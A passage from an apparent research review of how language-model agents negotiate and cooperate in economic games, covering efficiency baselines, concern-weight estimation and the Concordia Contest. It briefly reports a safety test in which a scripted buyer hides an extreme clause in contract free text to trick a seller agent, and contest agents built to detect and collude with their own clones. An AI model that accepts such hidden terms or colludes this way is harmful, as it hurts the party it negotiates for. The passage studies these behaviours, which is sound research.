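| Bayesian equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |

Only the buyer has private information, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply. In equilibrium, the two sides lose 3.6% of the surplus, all of it through delay, so private information can explain little of the 34% that the language models lost after discounting. Before discounting, the models fell short by 4.6 percentage points. Nearly two thirds of this shortfall came from poor contract terms, 24% from failed talks, and 12% from contracts that lost money for one side.

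Discounting for delay changes the ranking of the models. Qwen3-Max and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash both had an efficiency of 98.7% before discounting, but Qwen3-Max took more rounds. After discounting, its efficiency was 50.8%, the lowest of the nine models, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest, at 79.3%.

How much this difference matters is debatable, because the discount factors are only numbers in the prompt. A round takes seconds, and the agents lose nothing by waiting. The study therefore treats discounted efficiency as a stress test, not an estimate of real losses.

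The same doubt applies to every reference point, because each depends on the agent trying to earn the points described in its prompt. A model might instead aim for an agreement that sounds reasonable, and its distance from the optimum would then reflect different goals as well as a lack of skill.

The surplus split in the supply-chain game is hard to interpret for this reason. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, with discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 13%, but buyers played by the models got 40.2%. When the seller was less patient, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 91%, but the models got 70.9%. The buyer's share therefore changed in the direction the equilibrium predicts, but by only 31 percentage points instead of 78.

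Either a preference for even splits or a failure to work out how much patience is worth would produce this pattern. The opening offers give some support to the second explanation. Sellers that moved first proposed 60.5 units on average, almost exactly halfway between the two demand levels, whereas in equilibrium they would offer terms that lead the buyer to reveal its type. This suggests that the models relied on rules of thumb, so their relatively even splits aren't clear evidence of fairness.

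Scores also leave out any terms the designer didn't list. In a small AgenticPay safety test, Liu and colleagues had a scripted buyer offer the full asking price but slip an extreme condition into the contract's free text, such as a right to refunds for a century. A seller that accepted would appear to have an excellent deal if researchers scored only the listed terms.

### When equilibrium is the selfish outcome

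In some games, equilibrium play is what a critic would call selfish. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Game-theoretic LLM* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both would score more if both cooperated.

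The study also included the stag hunt, in which two hunters get 3 points each if both hunt a stag, while a hunter who goes for a hare always gets 1. This game has two equilibria, with both hunting the stag or both hunting hares. The table gives the share of ten games in which each 2024 model reached the stated outcome:

| Outcome | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | o1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
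| Mutual defection, without talking | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Mutual defection, after talking | 0% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Either stag-hunt equilibrium, without talking | 60% | 80% | 90% | 40% |
| Both hunt the stag, without talking | 30% | 40% | 0% | 10% |
| Both hunt the stag, after talking | 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% |

Four rounds of talk moved every model except o1 from mutual defection toward mutual cooperation, which raised each player's payoff from 1 point to 3. The study scores this as a decline in performance and attributes it to unjustified trust in the other player. That criticism is fair if an agent's only goal is its own payoff, since it could have talked and then defected. However, the performance score is misleading as a measure of cooperation, because the agents that did best for the pair received the lowest marks.

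In the stag hunt, a high equilibrium rate can hide a failure to coordinate on the better equilibrium. Without talking, Claude 3 Opus reached an equilibrium in 90% of games, the highest rate of the four models, but it was the worse equilibrium every time.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) showed that a prompt can move a newer model from one reference point to another. In their main game, agents running on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. An agent that bids x against a rival's bid of y gets a payoff of 2x / (x + y) − x. In equilibrium, both bid 0.5, and each gets half the resource and a payoff of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they still get half each, but their payoffs rise to 0.9. Each then has a strong incentive to cheat, because an agent facing a bid of 0.1 can raise its payoff to about 1.2 by bidding 0.35.

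Agents prompted to maximize their payoff in the current round alone converged on the equilibrium. Another prompt instructed agents to maximize their total payoff over ten rounds. It explained that lower bids would benefit everyone, set a "low-bid cooperation state" as the goal, and advised agents to signal willingness to cooperate and to punish a rival that took advantage. Over three successive runs, two agents with this prompt approached the Pareto front and settled at the welfare optimum, the outcome with the highest combined payoff.

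The result shows that the model could carry out a cooperative plan, but the prompt supplied both the goal and the strategy. Both groups of agents followed their instructions, yet an evaluator would mark down the cooperating agents if the target were the equilibrium, and the other agents if it were the welfare optimum.

In a second game, where firms choose how much to produce, the agents seemed to cooperate for strategic reasons rather than because they had come to care about each other. Yao and colleagues used each choice to calculate the concern weight w, the weight an agent appeared to give the other's payoff. In one run, w rose from 0 to 1 over the first five rounds as the agents cut production in turn. Near the end of a game, it fell to 0.6 for one agent in the ninth round. In the last round, when there was no future cooperation to protect, an agent chose the output that was best for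 itself alone, which gives a weight of 0.

The agents also didn't behave like consistent maximizers of their own payoff. In games with more than two agents, they learned to cooperate when they could see each other's actions, but acted erratically when they saw only the total. An agent needs only the total to calculate its own payoff, so hiding the individual actions should not have affected an agent that was only maximizing that payoff.

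### Reporting more than one reference point

Because no single optimum suits every purpose, a defensible comparison reports several, along with the information that each one assumes. If the parties in the building game agreed to build jointly at North, it might look like this:

| Comparison | Result for North | Information and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto front | On the front | Each party's ranking of all deals |
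| Nash solution | 67%, after the cube root | All scores and disagreement payoffs |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Worst-off party gets 20% of its maximum, compared with 50% at Middle | All scores and disagreement payoffs |
| Equilibrium if A makes a single final offer | Matches it | Selfish parties, and A knows which deals the others will accept |
| Core | Stable if all must agree, but not under majority rule | All scores and the voting rule |
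| Random acceptable deal | Joint gain of 90, compared with 56 on average | The list of acceptable deals |

The last row is the baseline of picking one of the five acceptable deals at random, which would achieve 62% of the largest joint gain on average. A group of agents that reached 65% would therefore have added very little by negotiating. In the harbor game, the same baseline averages 60.5 points, compared with a maximum of 69.8.

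A baseline can also be a simple bargaining procedure. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, a model that made gradual concessions reached better contracts than the language-model agents did. On average, 84.9% of the agents' contracts benefited both sides, so agents accepted some deals that left them worse off. When a simple procedure does better with the same information, it is less plausible that agents fell short of the theoretical optimum because it was out of reach.

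## Telling concern for others from strategy, error and obedience

We can't tell why an agent bargained as it did just from its distance from an optimum. Suppose that in the building game, A proposes building jointly at Middle, although its best deal is North. A gives up 35 points, and B and C gain 25 between them. A may have made the proposal out of concern for B and C, as a strategy, by mistake, or because it was following instructions.

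A may value the others' gains. If it counts each of their points as w of its own, North is worth 70 + 20w and Middle is worth 35 + 45w, so A prefers Middle when w is above 1.4. (Above 2, it would prefer South.)

A may instead be purely selfish and expect North to be refused. If A thinks North will be accepted with probability p and Middle is certain to pass, North is worth 70p to it on average and Middle is worth 35, so it proposes Middle whenever p is below 50%.

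A may also have made a mistake, such as mixing up the points for North and Middle. Or it may have been following an instruction in its prompt to compromise, as in the six-party game.

These causes can combine. With a concern weight of 0.5, A would propose North if acceptance were certain, but it proposes Middle if it thinks North has less than a 72% chance of being accepted. A single proposal is therefore compatible with many combinations of generosity and caution.

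Researchers can separate the causes by changing the situation and checking whether A still proposes Middle:

| Why A proposes Middle | A decides alone | A gets a correct list of its own scores | Nobody tells A to compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its concern weight is 1.5 | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| It expects a refusal at North | North | Middle | Middle |
| It misread its score sheet | Middle | North | Middle |
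| Its prompt says to compromise | Middle | Middle | North |

The table assumes that A is otherwise selfish and that each change affects only one cause. The second assumption often fails in practice.

### Letting one party decide alone

In a *dictator game*, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benevolent Dictators?* that generosity in this game can't be strategic, because the recipient can't refuse.

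In the building game, C is a good party to put in charge because Middle is never its best choice, whatever its concern weight w. South is worth 25 + 50w to C, Middle 20 + 60w and North 15 + 75w, so C does best with South if w is below 0.4 and with North if w is above 0.4. If C picks Middle, it has either made a mistake or acted on a motive that a single concern weight leaves out.

Putting B in charge tests whether a model will help others when it can do so without losing points. B gains 25 points at both Middle and South, but the others gain 55 at Middle and 50 at South. A model that repeatedly picks Middle as B and South as C behaves as if its concern weight were between 0 and 0.4, assuming the weight is the same in both roles.

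Researchers can test whether the risk of refusal raises offers by comparing the dictator game with the *ultimatum game*, in which the recipient may refuse and leave both players with nothing. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, found that five of ten models offered more when the recipient could refuse. The risk of refusal therefore probably doesn't explain the other five models' offers, although a model that overlooked the recipient's power to refuse would behave the same way.

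A proposer's fear of rejection can also be groundless. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), GPT would accept as little as $1 in all 100 runs, so a selfish proposer could have offered it almost nothing.

Einwiller and colleagues tested eight older models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3 Haiku, with ten neutral wordings of the dictator game. Most models typically split the money evenly, while people give away about 28% on average. A concern weight w doesn't easily explain an even split. When each dollar given costs the agent a dollar, it should keep everything if w is below 1 and give everything away if w is above 1. An agent that gives half may dislike inequality, or it may have learned a rule that half is fair.

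Changing the price of giving can separate different reasons for giving. In one prompt from *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), the dictator divides $100, and the recipient gets $4 for every dollar the dictator gives up. An agent with a concern weight above 0.25 should give away all $100. An agent that wants equal payoffs should give $20, which leaves both players with $80, and one that halves the money should give $50.

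These tests work poorly if the model recognizes the game. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), the agents sometimes named the ultimatum game in their reasoning. GPT-4 played the classic version rationally but did not fully adapt when the researchers added a third turn. Its choices in the classic version may have come from descriptions of the game in its training data. A less familiar setting, such as the building site, reduces this risk but requires more arithmetic, which makes errors more likely.

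### Changing the instructions

Researchers can test for obedience by keeping the payoffs fixed and changing the prompt. In *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, Noh and Chang (2024) had copies of GPT-4 Turbo divide $100 over at most six rounds. Each copy's prompt described it as high or low in one of five personality traits. When an agent low in agreeableness made the first offer to one high in agreeableness, it averaged $67 in the games that ended in agreement. Both agents used the same model and had the same payoffs, so the advantage came from the instructions.

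But every agent in that study had a personality, so the results don't show how GPT-4 Turbo bargained without one. In a version with three kinds of food to divide, 130 games reached the last round, and in 49% of them an agent refused the final offer and got nothing. Noh and Chang suggest that these agents were being vindictive, but an agent that had lost track of the deadline would also have refused.

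A neutral prompt provides a baseline. Einwiller and colleagues varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. They compared an empty prompt with short ones such as "You are a helpful assistant" and longer ones from commercial products. The short prompts usually made little difference. DeepSeek's product prompt made several models markedly more generous, so an agent's apparent generosity may depend on the product it runs in.

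No prompt is completely neutral. Telling an agent to maximize its points asks it to be selfish, and giving it no goal leaves it to guess what the experimenter wants. *General Social Agents* (2025) controls for the effect of adding any instruction at all by comparing agents given instructions about self-interest, efficiency and inequality with agents given irrelevant interests, such as taxidermy and swimming.

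Agents also don't always follow instructions, which makes obedience harder to detect. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) assigned greedy, fair or selfless beliefs to agents in ultimatum games. Proposers assigned selfless beliefs should have kept at most 30% of the money, but in a check of four newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, they did not consistently do so.

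Even without an instruction to compromise, a model that learned to be agreeable in training may give way to anyone who asks. Researchers can distinguish this habit from concern for others by varying how much the others gain from a concession. An agent with a positive concern weight should concede more readily when the others gain more, while an agent that merely gives in should concede just as readily whatever they gain.

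### Estimating the concern weight from many choices

One choice can only place w above or below a threshold. With many choices, researchers can estimate w even if the agent sometimes makes mistakes. They usually do this with a *logit model*, which assumes that the agent is more likely to choose a deal the more it values that deal:

U(d) = own gain + w × others' combined gain

P(d) = (1 − ε) × exp(βU(d)) / Σₖ exp(βU(k)) + ε / m

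P(d) is the probability of choosing deal d, and the sum runs over all m available deals. The parameter β measures consistency. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at high values it almost always picks the deal it values most. The lapse rate ε is the probability of a choice unrelated to the payoffs. Researchers then estimate the values of w, β and ε that best fit the observed choices.

Suppose C decides alone 100 times among the three joint deals and picks South 44 times, Middle 29 times and North 27 times. If there are no lapses, the ratios between these counts give two equations:

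β(5 − 10w) = ln(44/29) and β(10 − 25w) = ln(44/27)

The solution is w ≈ 0.31 and β ≈ 0.22. Moving just two choices from North to Middle would lower w to 0.22, so researchers need more choices than this, preferably from games with different payoffs.

The model also assumes that researchers know what the agent expects to happen. Suppose a selfish A always proposes Middle because it expects the others to refuse North. A researcher who leaves out that expectation would estimate w to be between 1.4 and 2, and would mistake an incorrect or cautious belief for generosity.

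Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, reduced this problem by pairing each model with a scripted partner and telling the model the partner's rule. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games, where players could contribute to a shared good, prevent a collective loss or draw on a common resource. Their version of the logit model also allows for short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating moves, with separate weights for inequality and for effects on the environment.

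Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 simpler tests, such as dividing money with a passive recipient. Without persona instructions, all three models weighted their own and their partner's payoffs about equally in these tests (a w of about 1), but their estimated w in the games was close to 0.

The models also earned more for themselves in the last round of the games than the simpler tests predicted. There were no later rounds to plan for, so poor long-term planning can't be the whole explanation. A model's concern weight seems to depend on the kind of task, so a value measured in a dictator game may not carry over to a negotiation.

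Instructions had a large effect in the games. Models told to care only about their own payoff put an average of 5% of their payoff weight on the partner, while models told to care only about the partner's payoff put 93% on it. An estimated concern weight therefore describes how an agent acts, which may be a result of its prompt. Abels and colleagues also caution that fitting preferences and errors together doesn't guarantee that there is only one way to separate them.

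### Social value orientation

Psychologists express the balance between self and others as an angle called *social value orientation*. In *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019), a person at angle θ gives weight cos θ to their own payoff and sin θ to the other person's. The concern weight w is the second weight divided by the first, or tan θ. Pure self-interest is 0° and equal regard is 45°.

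The usual test is the Slider Measure, which Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, gave to eight language models. It has six items, each with nine ways to allocate points between oneself and another person. In one item, the respondent gets 85 points whatever they choose, while the other person gets anything from 15 to 85. This resembles B's choice between Middle and South, where generosity is free. The angle comes from the average allocations:

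θ = arctan[(average for other − 50) / (average for self − 50)]

People with angles above 57.15° count as altruists, those between 22.45° and 57.15° as prosocial, those between −12.04° and 22.45° as individualistic, and those below −12.04° as competitive. The border between individualistic and prosocial corresponds to a w of 0.41, almost exactly where C switches from South to North.

The slider gives only an approximate concern weight, because it averages the points that people allocate and doesn't measure their weights directly. These are the angles for respondents who follow a fixed concern weight without error:

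| Concern weight | Angle if w = tan θ | Angle on the slider |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 11° | 8° |
| 0.7 | 35° | 37° |
| 1.5 | 56° | 53° |
| 3 | 72° | 61° |

Someone who always chooses the most equal allocation gets the same 37° as a respondent with a concern weight of 0.7. In the building game, the first would choose South as C, and the second would choose North. The six basic items can't distinguish these motives, but the full scale has nine more that are meant to.

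The scale also needs adjusting for games with more than two parties. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) defines the angle using the average reward of the other players. In a three-party game, that halves the weight on each party's points, so an agent at 35° has a w of 0.35 instead of 0.7. As C, it would choose South instead of North. In that study, the prompt gave each agent its angle, and agents with more selfish angles rejected more trades and more often asked for more than they offered.

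When Saponara and colleagues measured the models' own angles, the results depended on whether the models chose as participants or predicted a participant's choice, and on whether the options appeared in normal or reverse order. With the options in normal order, GPT-5.4 was self-interested when choosing for itself but prosocial when predicting someone else's choice. Reversing the options lowered the angle for some models and raised it for GPT-5.4, although a stable preference should not depend on their order.

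The same models also played a centipede game, in which two players take turns either ending the game with 75% of a growing pot or passing it on. On average, Saponara and colleagues found no relationship between a model's own angle and its choices. But when the researchers gave the models a person's slider answers and told them to act accordingly, more prosocial answers generally made the models less likely to end the game. The models could therefore act out an orientation they were given, even though the test had not revealed a stable one of their own.

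Error may also explain some choices. Three of the eight models passed a comprehension test about the centipede game less than 23% of the time, so their moves may be weak evidence of what they would prefer if they understood the rules. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning, which may have made errors more common.

### Knowing what the other side wants

Showing an agent the other parties' scores can help separate generosity from self-interest, because a selfish agent should use the information to gain more for itself and a generous one to help the others.

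In the building game, a selfish agent and one concerned for others could both end up proposing North. If A is selfish and avoids North only because the others might refuse it, A would switch to North on learning that B and C score above their thresholds there. If C has a concern weight of 1, it would also switch to North on learning how much A gains. The effect on the proposer's own score distinguishes the two cases, since A gains 35 points by moving from Middle to North, while C loses 10 by moving from South to North.

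Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, used this approach with a buyer and a seller negotiating ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, model and warranty. Each agent had its own randomly drawn weights for these terms. Copies of Qwen3-235B played both sides, with 100 negotiations in each of four conditions. The conditions differed in whether neither agent, one agent or both received a ranked summary of what the other wanted.

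The researchers first checked whether agents understood this information. A separate language model read each agent's private reasoning and listed the agent's beliefs about which terms the other side cared about and which direction it preferred, such as a lower price. A belief counted as correct if the term was among the other side's five most important and the direction was right. For informed buyers, accuracy exceeded 70% by the middle of the talks. It rose more slowly for sellers, but informed buyers and sellers were both much more accurate than uninformed ones.

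Cosentino and colleagues then linked each belief to the agent's next offer. Their measure of concession is

c = Σ max(0, b_f × Δ_f)

where the sum covers every term f that the agent mentioned when reasoning about the other side. b_f is +1 or −1, depending on whether the agent believes the other side wants more or less of that term, and Δ_f is the change in the agent's offer. If a seller believes that the buyer wants a lower price and cuts its price by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, this adds 0.2 to c.

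A second measure shows whether the agent got anything in return:

g = (1/K) × Σ sign(θₖ) × Δₖ

Here g is the average change in the agent's K most important terms, where a change counts as positive if it favors the agent, and θₖ is the agent's own weight for term k. If the seller's top two terms are price and down payment, and the seller raises the down payment by 0.3 while cutting the price by 0.2, g is 0.05. A good trade should have both c and g above zero.

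The concession measure counts a move as a concession whether or not the agent gives anything up. If both sides want a sedan, for example, offering one counts as a concession even though it is a compatible choice. Readers therefore need to interpret the two measures together.

For the final deals, Cosentino and colleagues rescaled each side's payoff so that 0 is its worst possible contract and 1 its ideal. They also measured the distance from the deal to the nearest point on the Pareto front and to the Nash solution. The average payoffs were:

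| Who knew the other's preferences | Buyer | Seller | No deal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer's payoff rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. A seller that weighted the buyer's payoff at more than 0.64 times its own would prefer this outcome, so the payoffs alone are consistent with generosity.

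The failed talks weaken this interpretation, because the averages appear to cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. If failures count as zero, the buyer's average payoff is 0.57 when neither side is informed and 0.56 when the seller is, while the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. Informing the seller therefore seems to have hurt the seller without helping the buyer overall.

The agents' behavior also depended on their role. Sellers tended to make offers that matched what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers tended to do the opposite. The same model played both roles, so a general concern for others can't explain the difference. The model may have learned that sellers accommodate customers. When the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller still helped the buyer and not the seller, but this time buyers were accommodating too.

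Poor strategy better explains much of what happened. When agents made concessions, their own gain g was usually close to zero or negative. The final price depended strongly on the first price either side mentioned and only weakly on how much the two sides cared about price. When the seller gave up its preferred model or interior, it didn't get a noticeably higher price in return.

Information did make the deals more efficient. In a separate set of negotiations, giving it to both sides reduced the average distance to the Pareto front from 0.084 to 0.053, though the distance to the Nash solution fell only from 0.240 to 0.228. Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to write down, before each offer, what they would concede and what they would demand in return. This brought the deals no closer to the front, and the share of failed talks rose from 13% to 20%.

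Agents may also have accommodated the other side out of obedience. The prompts told agents to maximize their own outcome, and told informed agents never to give away for free something the other side valued. But they also stressed that reaching a deal was important and that agents should seriously consider reasonable offers. Running the games without the advice to reach agreement would show how much of the accommodation it caused.

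### How far to trust an agent's stated reasons

Reasoning text was useful evidence of what the car buyers and sellers believed because Cosentino and colleagues could check those beliefs against the true weights. Researchers have nothing comparable to check motives against. An agent may write that it wants a fair deal when its choices follow a rule of thumb, or it may describe a clever strategy and then fail to carry it out.

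Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, found that some models made ultimatum-game offers that looked altruistic but described them in their reasoning as a way to reduce the risk of refusal. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, these models offered the other player more than half of the money.

If the explanation is accurate, the seemingly generous offers were self-interested. But a selfish proposer would need to offer more than half only if it believed the responder would probably refuse an even split, which is a strange belief. The models may have believed this, or they may have given a familiar explanation that had little influence on the amount they offered.

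A stated reason is more useful as a prediction to test. If A says it proposed Middle because B would refuse North, researchers can tell A that B will accept North and run the game again. If A still proposes Middle, the expected refusal was not the main cause. Researchers can test other reasons the same way. If an agent's stated reason is equality, its proposal should change when a different deal becomes the most equal one.

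Reasoning text can also rule out some errors. In the harbor game, the company's agent correctly calculated that a deal would leave it below its threshold but proposed the deal anyway, so the proposal was not an arithmetic mistake.

Researchers should be cautious about comparing how much agents explain themselves. Einwiller and colleagues found that DeepSeek's model gave more justifications when it divided money evenly than when it favored one side. Researchers searching for stated motives would therefore find more about its fair choices than its unfair ones. Public messages are weaker evidence than private reasoning, because an agent can gain by telling the others that it cares about them.

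### Whether motives matter for deployed agents

Distinguishing concern for others from strategy, error and obedience is arguably unnecessary for agents in real use. A company that sends an agent to negotiate cares about the deals it brings back, and a supplier who loses money on a bad deal is no better off because the agent meant well. Conduct is also easier to observe than motives. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* takes a related position on language, describing an agent as planning when its output resembles human planning, without implying that the underlying process is the same.

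The main reply is that motives help to predict conduct when incentives change. Suppose a company has tested A many times, and A always proposed Middle. Four different causes could each have produced those results. If A was selfish and feared refusal, it will switch to North once it can decide alone. If it has a concern weight of 1.5, it will stay at Middle even then. If it was following an instruction, it may switch when somebody edits its prompt, and if it was misreading its scores, it may switch after a software update.

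A concern weight can summarize an agent's choices without implying that the agent has feelings or human-like intentions, and it is useful if it predicts new choices. Abels and colleagues tested this by fitting their model to an agent's choices in one game and using it to predict the agent's choices in another. In most comparisons, these predictions were at least as accurate as predictions that assumed the agent optimally followed its actual persona instructions.

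That result supports measuring motives, but the researchers transferred the estimates of errors and habits along with the preferences, so we can't credit the success to the concern weight alone. The partners were scripted and the games were similar, so the method may work less well in open negotiations with unfamiliar agents.

Some of the estimated motives also changed between games. When Abels and colleagues told models to care only about the environment, the models placed an average weight of 0.985 on it in the game about preventing a collective loss but only 0.423 in the game about a common resource. A company that tested its agent only in the first game would badly overestimate how closely the agent would follow the same instruction in the second.

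## How partners and rules change the result

An agent's results depend on its partners and on the rules as well as on its own motives. Suppose that in the building game, a *firm* agent proposes its own best deal and refuses any that would give it less, while an *agreeable* agent proposes building jointly at Middle but accepts any deal that meets its threshold. Different mixtures of the two give these results:

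| Firm parties | Agreeable parties | Deal | Gains (A, B, C) | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| None | A, B, C | Middle, jointly | 35, 25, 20 | 80 |
| A | B, C | North, jointly | 70, 5, 15 | 90 |
| C | A, B | South, jointly | 25, 25, 25 | 75 |
| A, B, C | None | None | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

In the table, a group with a firm A achieves the largest possible joint gain when A's partners are agreeable, and no joint gain when they are firm.

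The number of votes needed for a deal also affects the result. If A and C are firm and B is agreeable, they reach no deal when all three must consent. If two votes were enough, B's vote would pass whichever of North and South came up first, and the same three agents would have a joint gain of 90 or 75 instead of 0.

A cooperation score describes how an agent behaves with particular partners under particular rules. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* announcement accounts for this by defining *cooperative intelligence* as how well an agent can pursue its own goals while also benefiting the group, in many settings and with many kinds of partner.

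### Five kinds of partner

| Partners | What the test measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the same model (self-play) | Whether the model can cooperate with itself | Copies share habits that other partners may lack |
| Other models (cross-play) | How the model does among the models tested | Adding or removing a model can change the ranking |
| Fixed scripts | How the model responds to a known strategy | Success may depend on quirks of the script |
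| Unfamiliar agents | Whether cooperation carries over to new partners | The organizers' choice of agents may be unrepresentative |
| People | How the model does with human partners | Samples are small, and people learn between games |

Self-play rewards agents that recognize their own habits in a partner. For example, two copies of a model that both treat the middle option as the natural compromise can settle on it without learning anything about each other's interests. *CORE* (2025), which measures the language of interacting agents, found that conversations in self-play were more symmetric and had a less varied vocabulary than those between different models.

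Researchers who train agents through self-play also worry that the agents will develop private conventions that fail with other partners. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested this by having independently trained driving agents drive together. They did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves, so self-play doesn't always create this problem. Private conventions may be more likely to develop in negotiation than in driving.

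A self-play result also depends on a model's skill in every role. *SocialGym* (2026) includes Werewolf, a non-bargaining game in which a minority of players hide their identity from the rest. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of games against other models but only 37% against copies of GPT-5-mini. Self-play can hide hard bargaining in a similar way, because both sides bargain equally hard.

Cross-play separates the effect of a role from the effect of the model playing it, provided that each model plays every role. In *PieArena*, every pair of models negotiates six times in each assignment of roles, and each model makes the first move in half of those games. This balancing removes the advantage of a good role or of moving first, but a model's score still depends on which other models it plays. For example, adding several accommodating models would raise the scores of those that demand the most.

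Researchers can also vary whether agents keep the same partner. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) pairs three models with each other and with themselves, in 720 games of four rounds each. Some agents keep their partner throughout and others change, so the researchers can distinguish a convention that works with one partner from a skill that transfers to new partners.

Scripted partners, such as the buyers and sellers in TERMS-Bench, give every model the same test, but the choice of script can still determine the ranking. For example, a player A that bargains firmly gains 70 points if B and C are scripted to accept any deal above their thresholds, but nothing if B is scripted to refuse North.

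### A weak model in a strong group

An early test of mixed groups used the six-party harbor game. Abdelnabi and colleagues replaced some GPT-4 agents with GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, and told every agent to compromise. These results are from 2023:

| Group | Games ending in an acceptable deal |
|---|---:|
| All GPT-4 | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 as the mayor and the union | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 as the company | 50% |
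| All GPT-3.5 | 20% |

GPT-3.5 did the most damage when it played the company, because the company makes the final proposal. All the parties were worse off in that case, including the five that still ran on GPT-4.

The 50% success rate doesn't measure either model's willingness to cooperate. The five GPT-4 agents had the same instructions as those in the group that succeeded 81% of the time. GPT-3.5 had trouble with arithmetic, so its lack of skill in one important role could have caused most of the decline.

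### The Concordia Contest

The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, tested whether agents could cooperate with partners their developers had not seen. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, December 2025) reports the results. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all of which ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so the teams competed on the code around the model, such as its memory, prompts and calculations.

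The agents described their actions in ordinary language, and a "game master", also based on a language model, decided what happened next. There were five types of scenario:

- *Haggling*: fruit merchants bargain over prices.
- *State formation*: the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders while keeping their own villagers' support.
- *Labor collective action*: workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning while others strike.
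- *Pub coordination*: friends with different favorite pubs try to meet, although a pub may be closed.
- *Reality show*: contestants talk before playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

The organizers tested each agent alongside background agents in two kinds of scenario. In *resident* scenarios, copies of the tested agent formed the majority, which showed whether they could keep cooperating when a few background agents did not. In *visitor* scenarios, the tested agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the others' customs. The background agents followed strategies such as naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperating only if others did.

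Resident scenarios keep some features of self-play, and some teams tried to use this. Secret AIgent was designed to detect its clones and cooperate with them. Sherlock looked for potential colluders and changed its strategy depending on whether it found any. They came 20th and 23rd out of 26 agents, so detecting copies was not enough to do well.

Smith and colleagues describe two scoring rules. Their general protocol scores an agent by the share of all agents in the group that cooperate. The contest ranked agents by their individual returns, in scenarios where cooperation was supposed to be beneficial. The two rules can rate a worker who keeps earning during a successful strike differently, because that worker benefits from others' cooperation without contributing to it.

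Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale where 0 is each scenario's lowest possible score and 1 is its highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called rational_agent.

Before the contest, the organizers labeled each scenario with the skills it was likely to need. The average agent's expected score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for each of these skills a scenario needed: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behavior. Persuasion was the main skill separating the top agents from the baseline. The lowest-scoring agents were particularly weak at discouraging antisocial behavior, a form of norm enforcement that involves recognizing and penalizing agents that don't cooperate.

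These estimates come from only 14 scenarios, which also differed in other ways, so the labeled skills may not have caused the low scores. The model tested was also a small one from 2024, and newer models may have different weaknesses.

In the final round, the five best agents and the baseline played against one another. The table gives their ranks in both rounds, with their Elo ratings, a measure of relative strength that is also common in chess:

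| Agent | First round | Final round |
|---|---:|---:|
| in2ai_megamind | 1st (1588) | 6th (1433) |
| fluffyagent | 2nd (1577) | 2nd (1538) |
| super_agent | 3rd (1566) | 4th (1476) |
| taehun_cgcal | 4th (1564) | 1st (1561) |
| loss_aversion_agent | 5th (1562) | 3rd (1533) |
| rational_agent | 16th (1477) | 5th (1459) |

The first-round winner came last in the final, behind the baseline. In the first round, it had led taehun_cgcal by only 24 points, which on the usual Elo scale means an expected score of about 53% in a direct match. In the final, taehun_cgcal led it by 128 points, which means an expected score of about 68% for taehun_cgcal.

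Part of this reversal depends on the ranking method. Three other methods also ranked taehun_cgcal first in the final, but they ranked in2ai_megamind fourth. The agent in2ai_megamind chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, while taehun_cgcal looked for common ground but still pursued its own profit. Taehun_cgcal's approach may work better among strong agents, but one contest isn't enough to establish that.

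### Changing the rules of a dilemma

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the underlying games fixed and changed the rules around them. It tested six agents: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Every prompt told the agent to maximize its own points.

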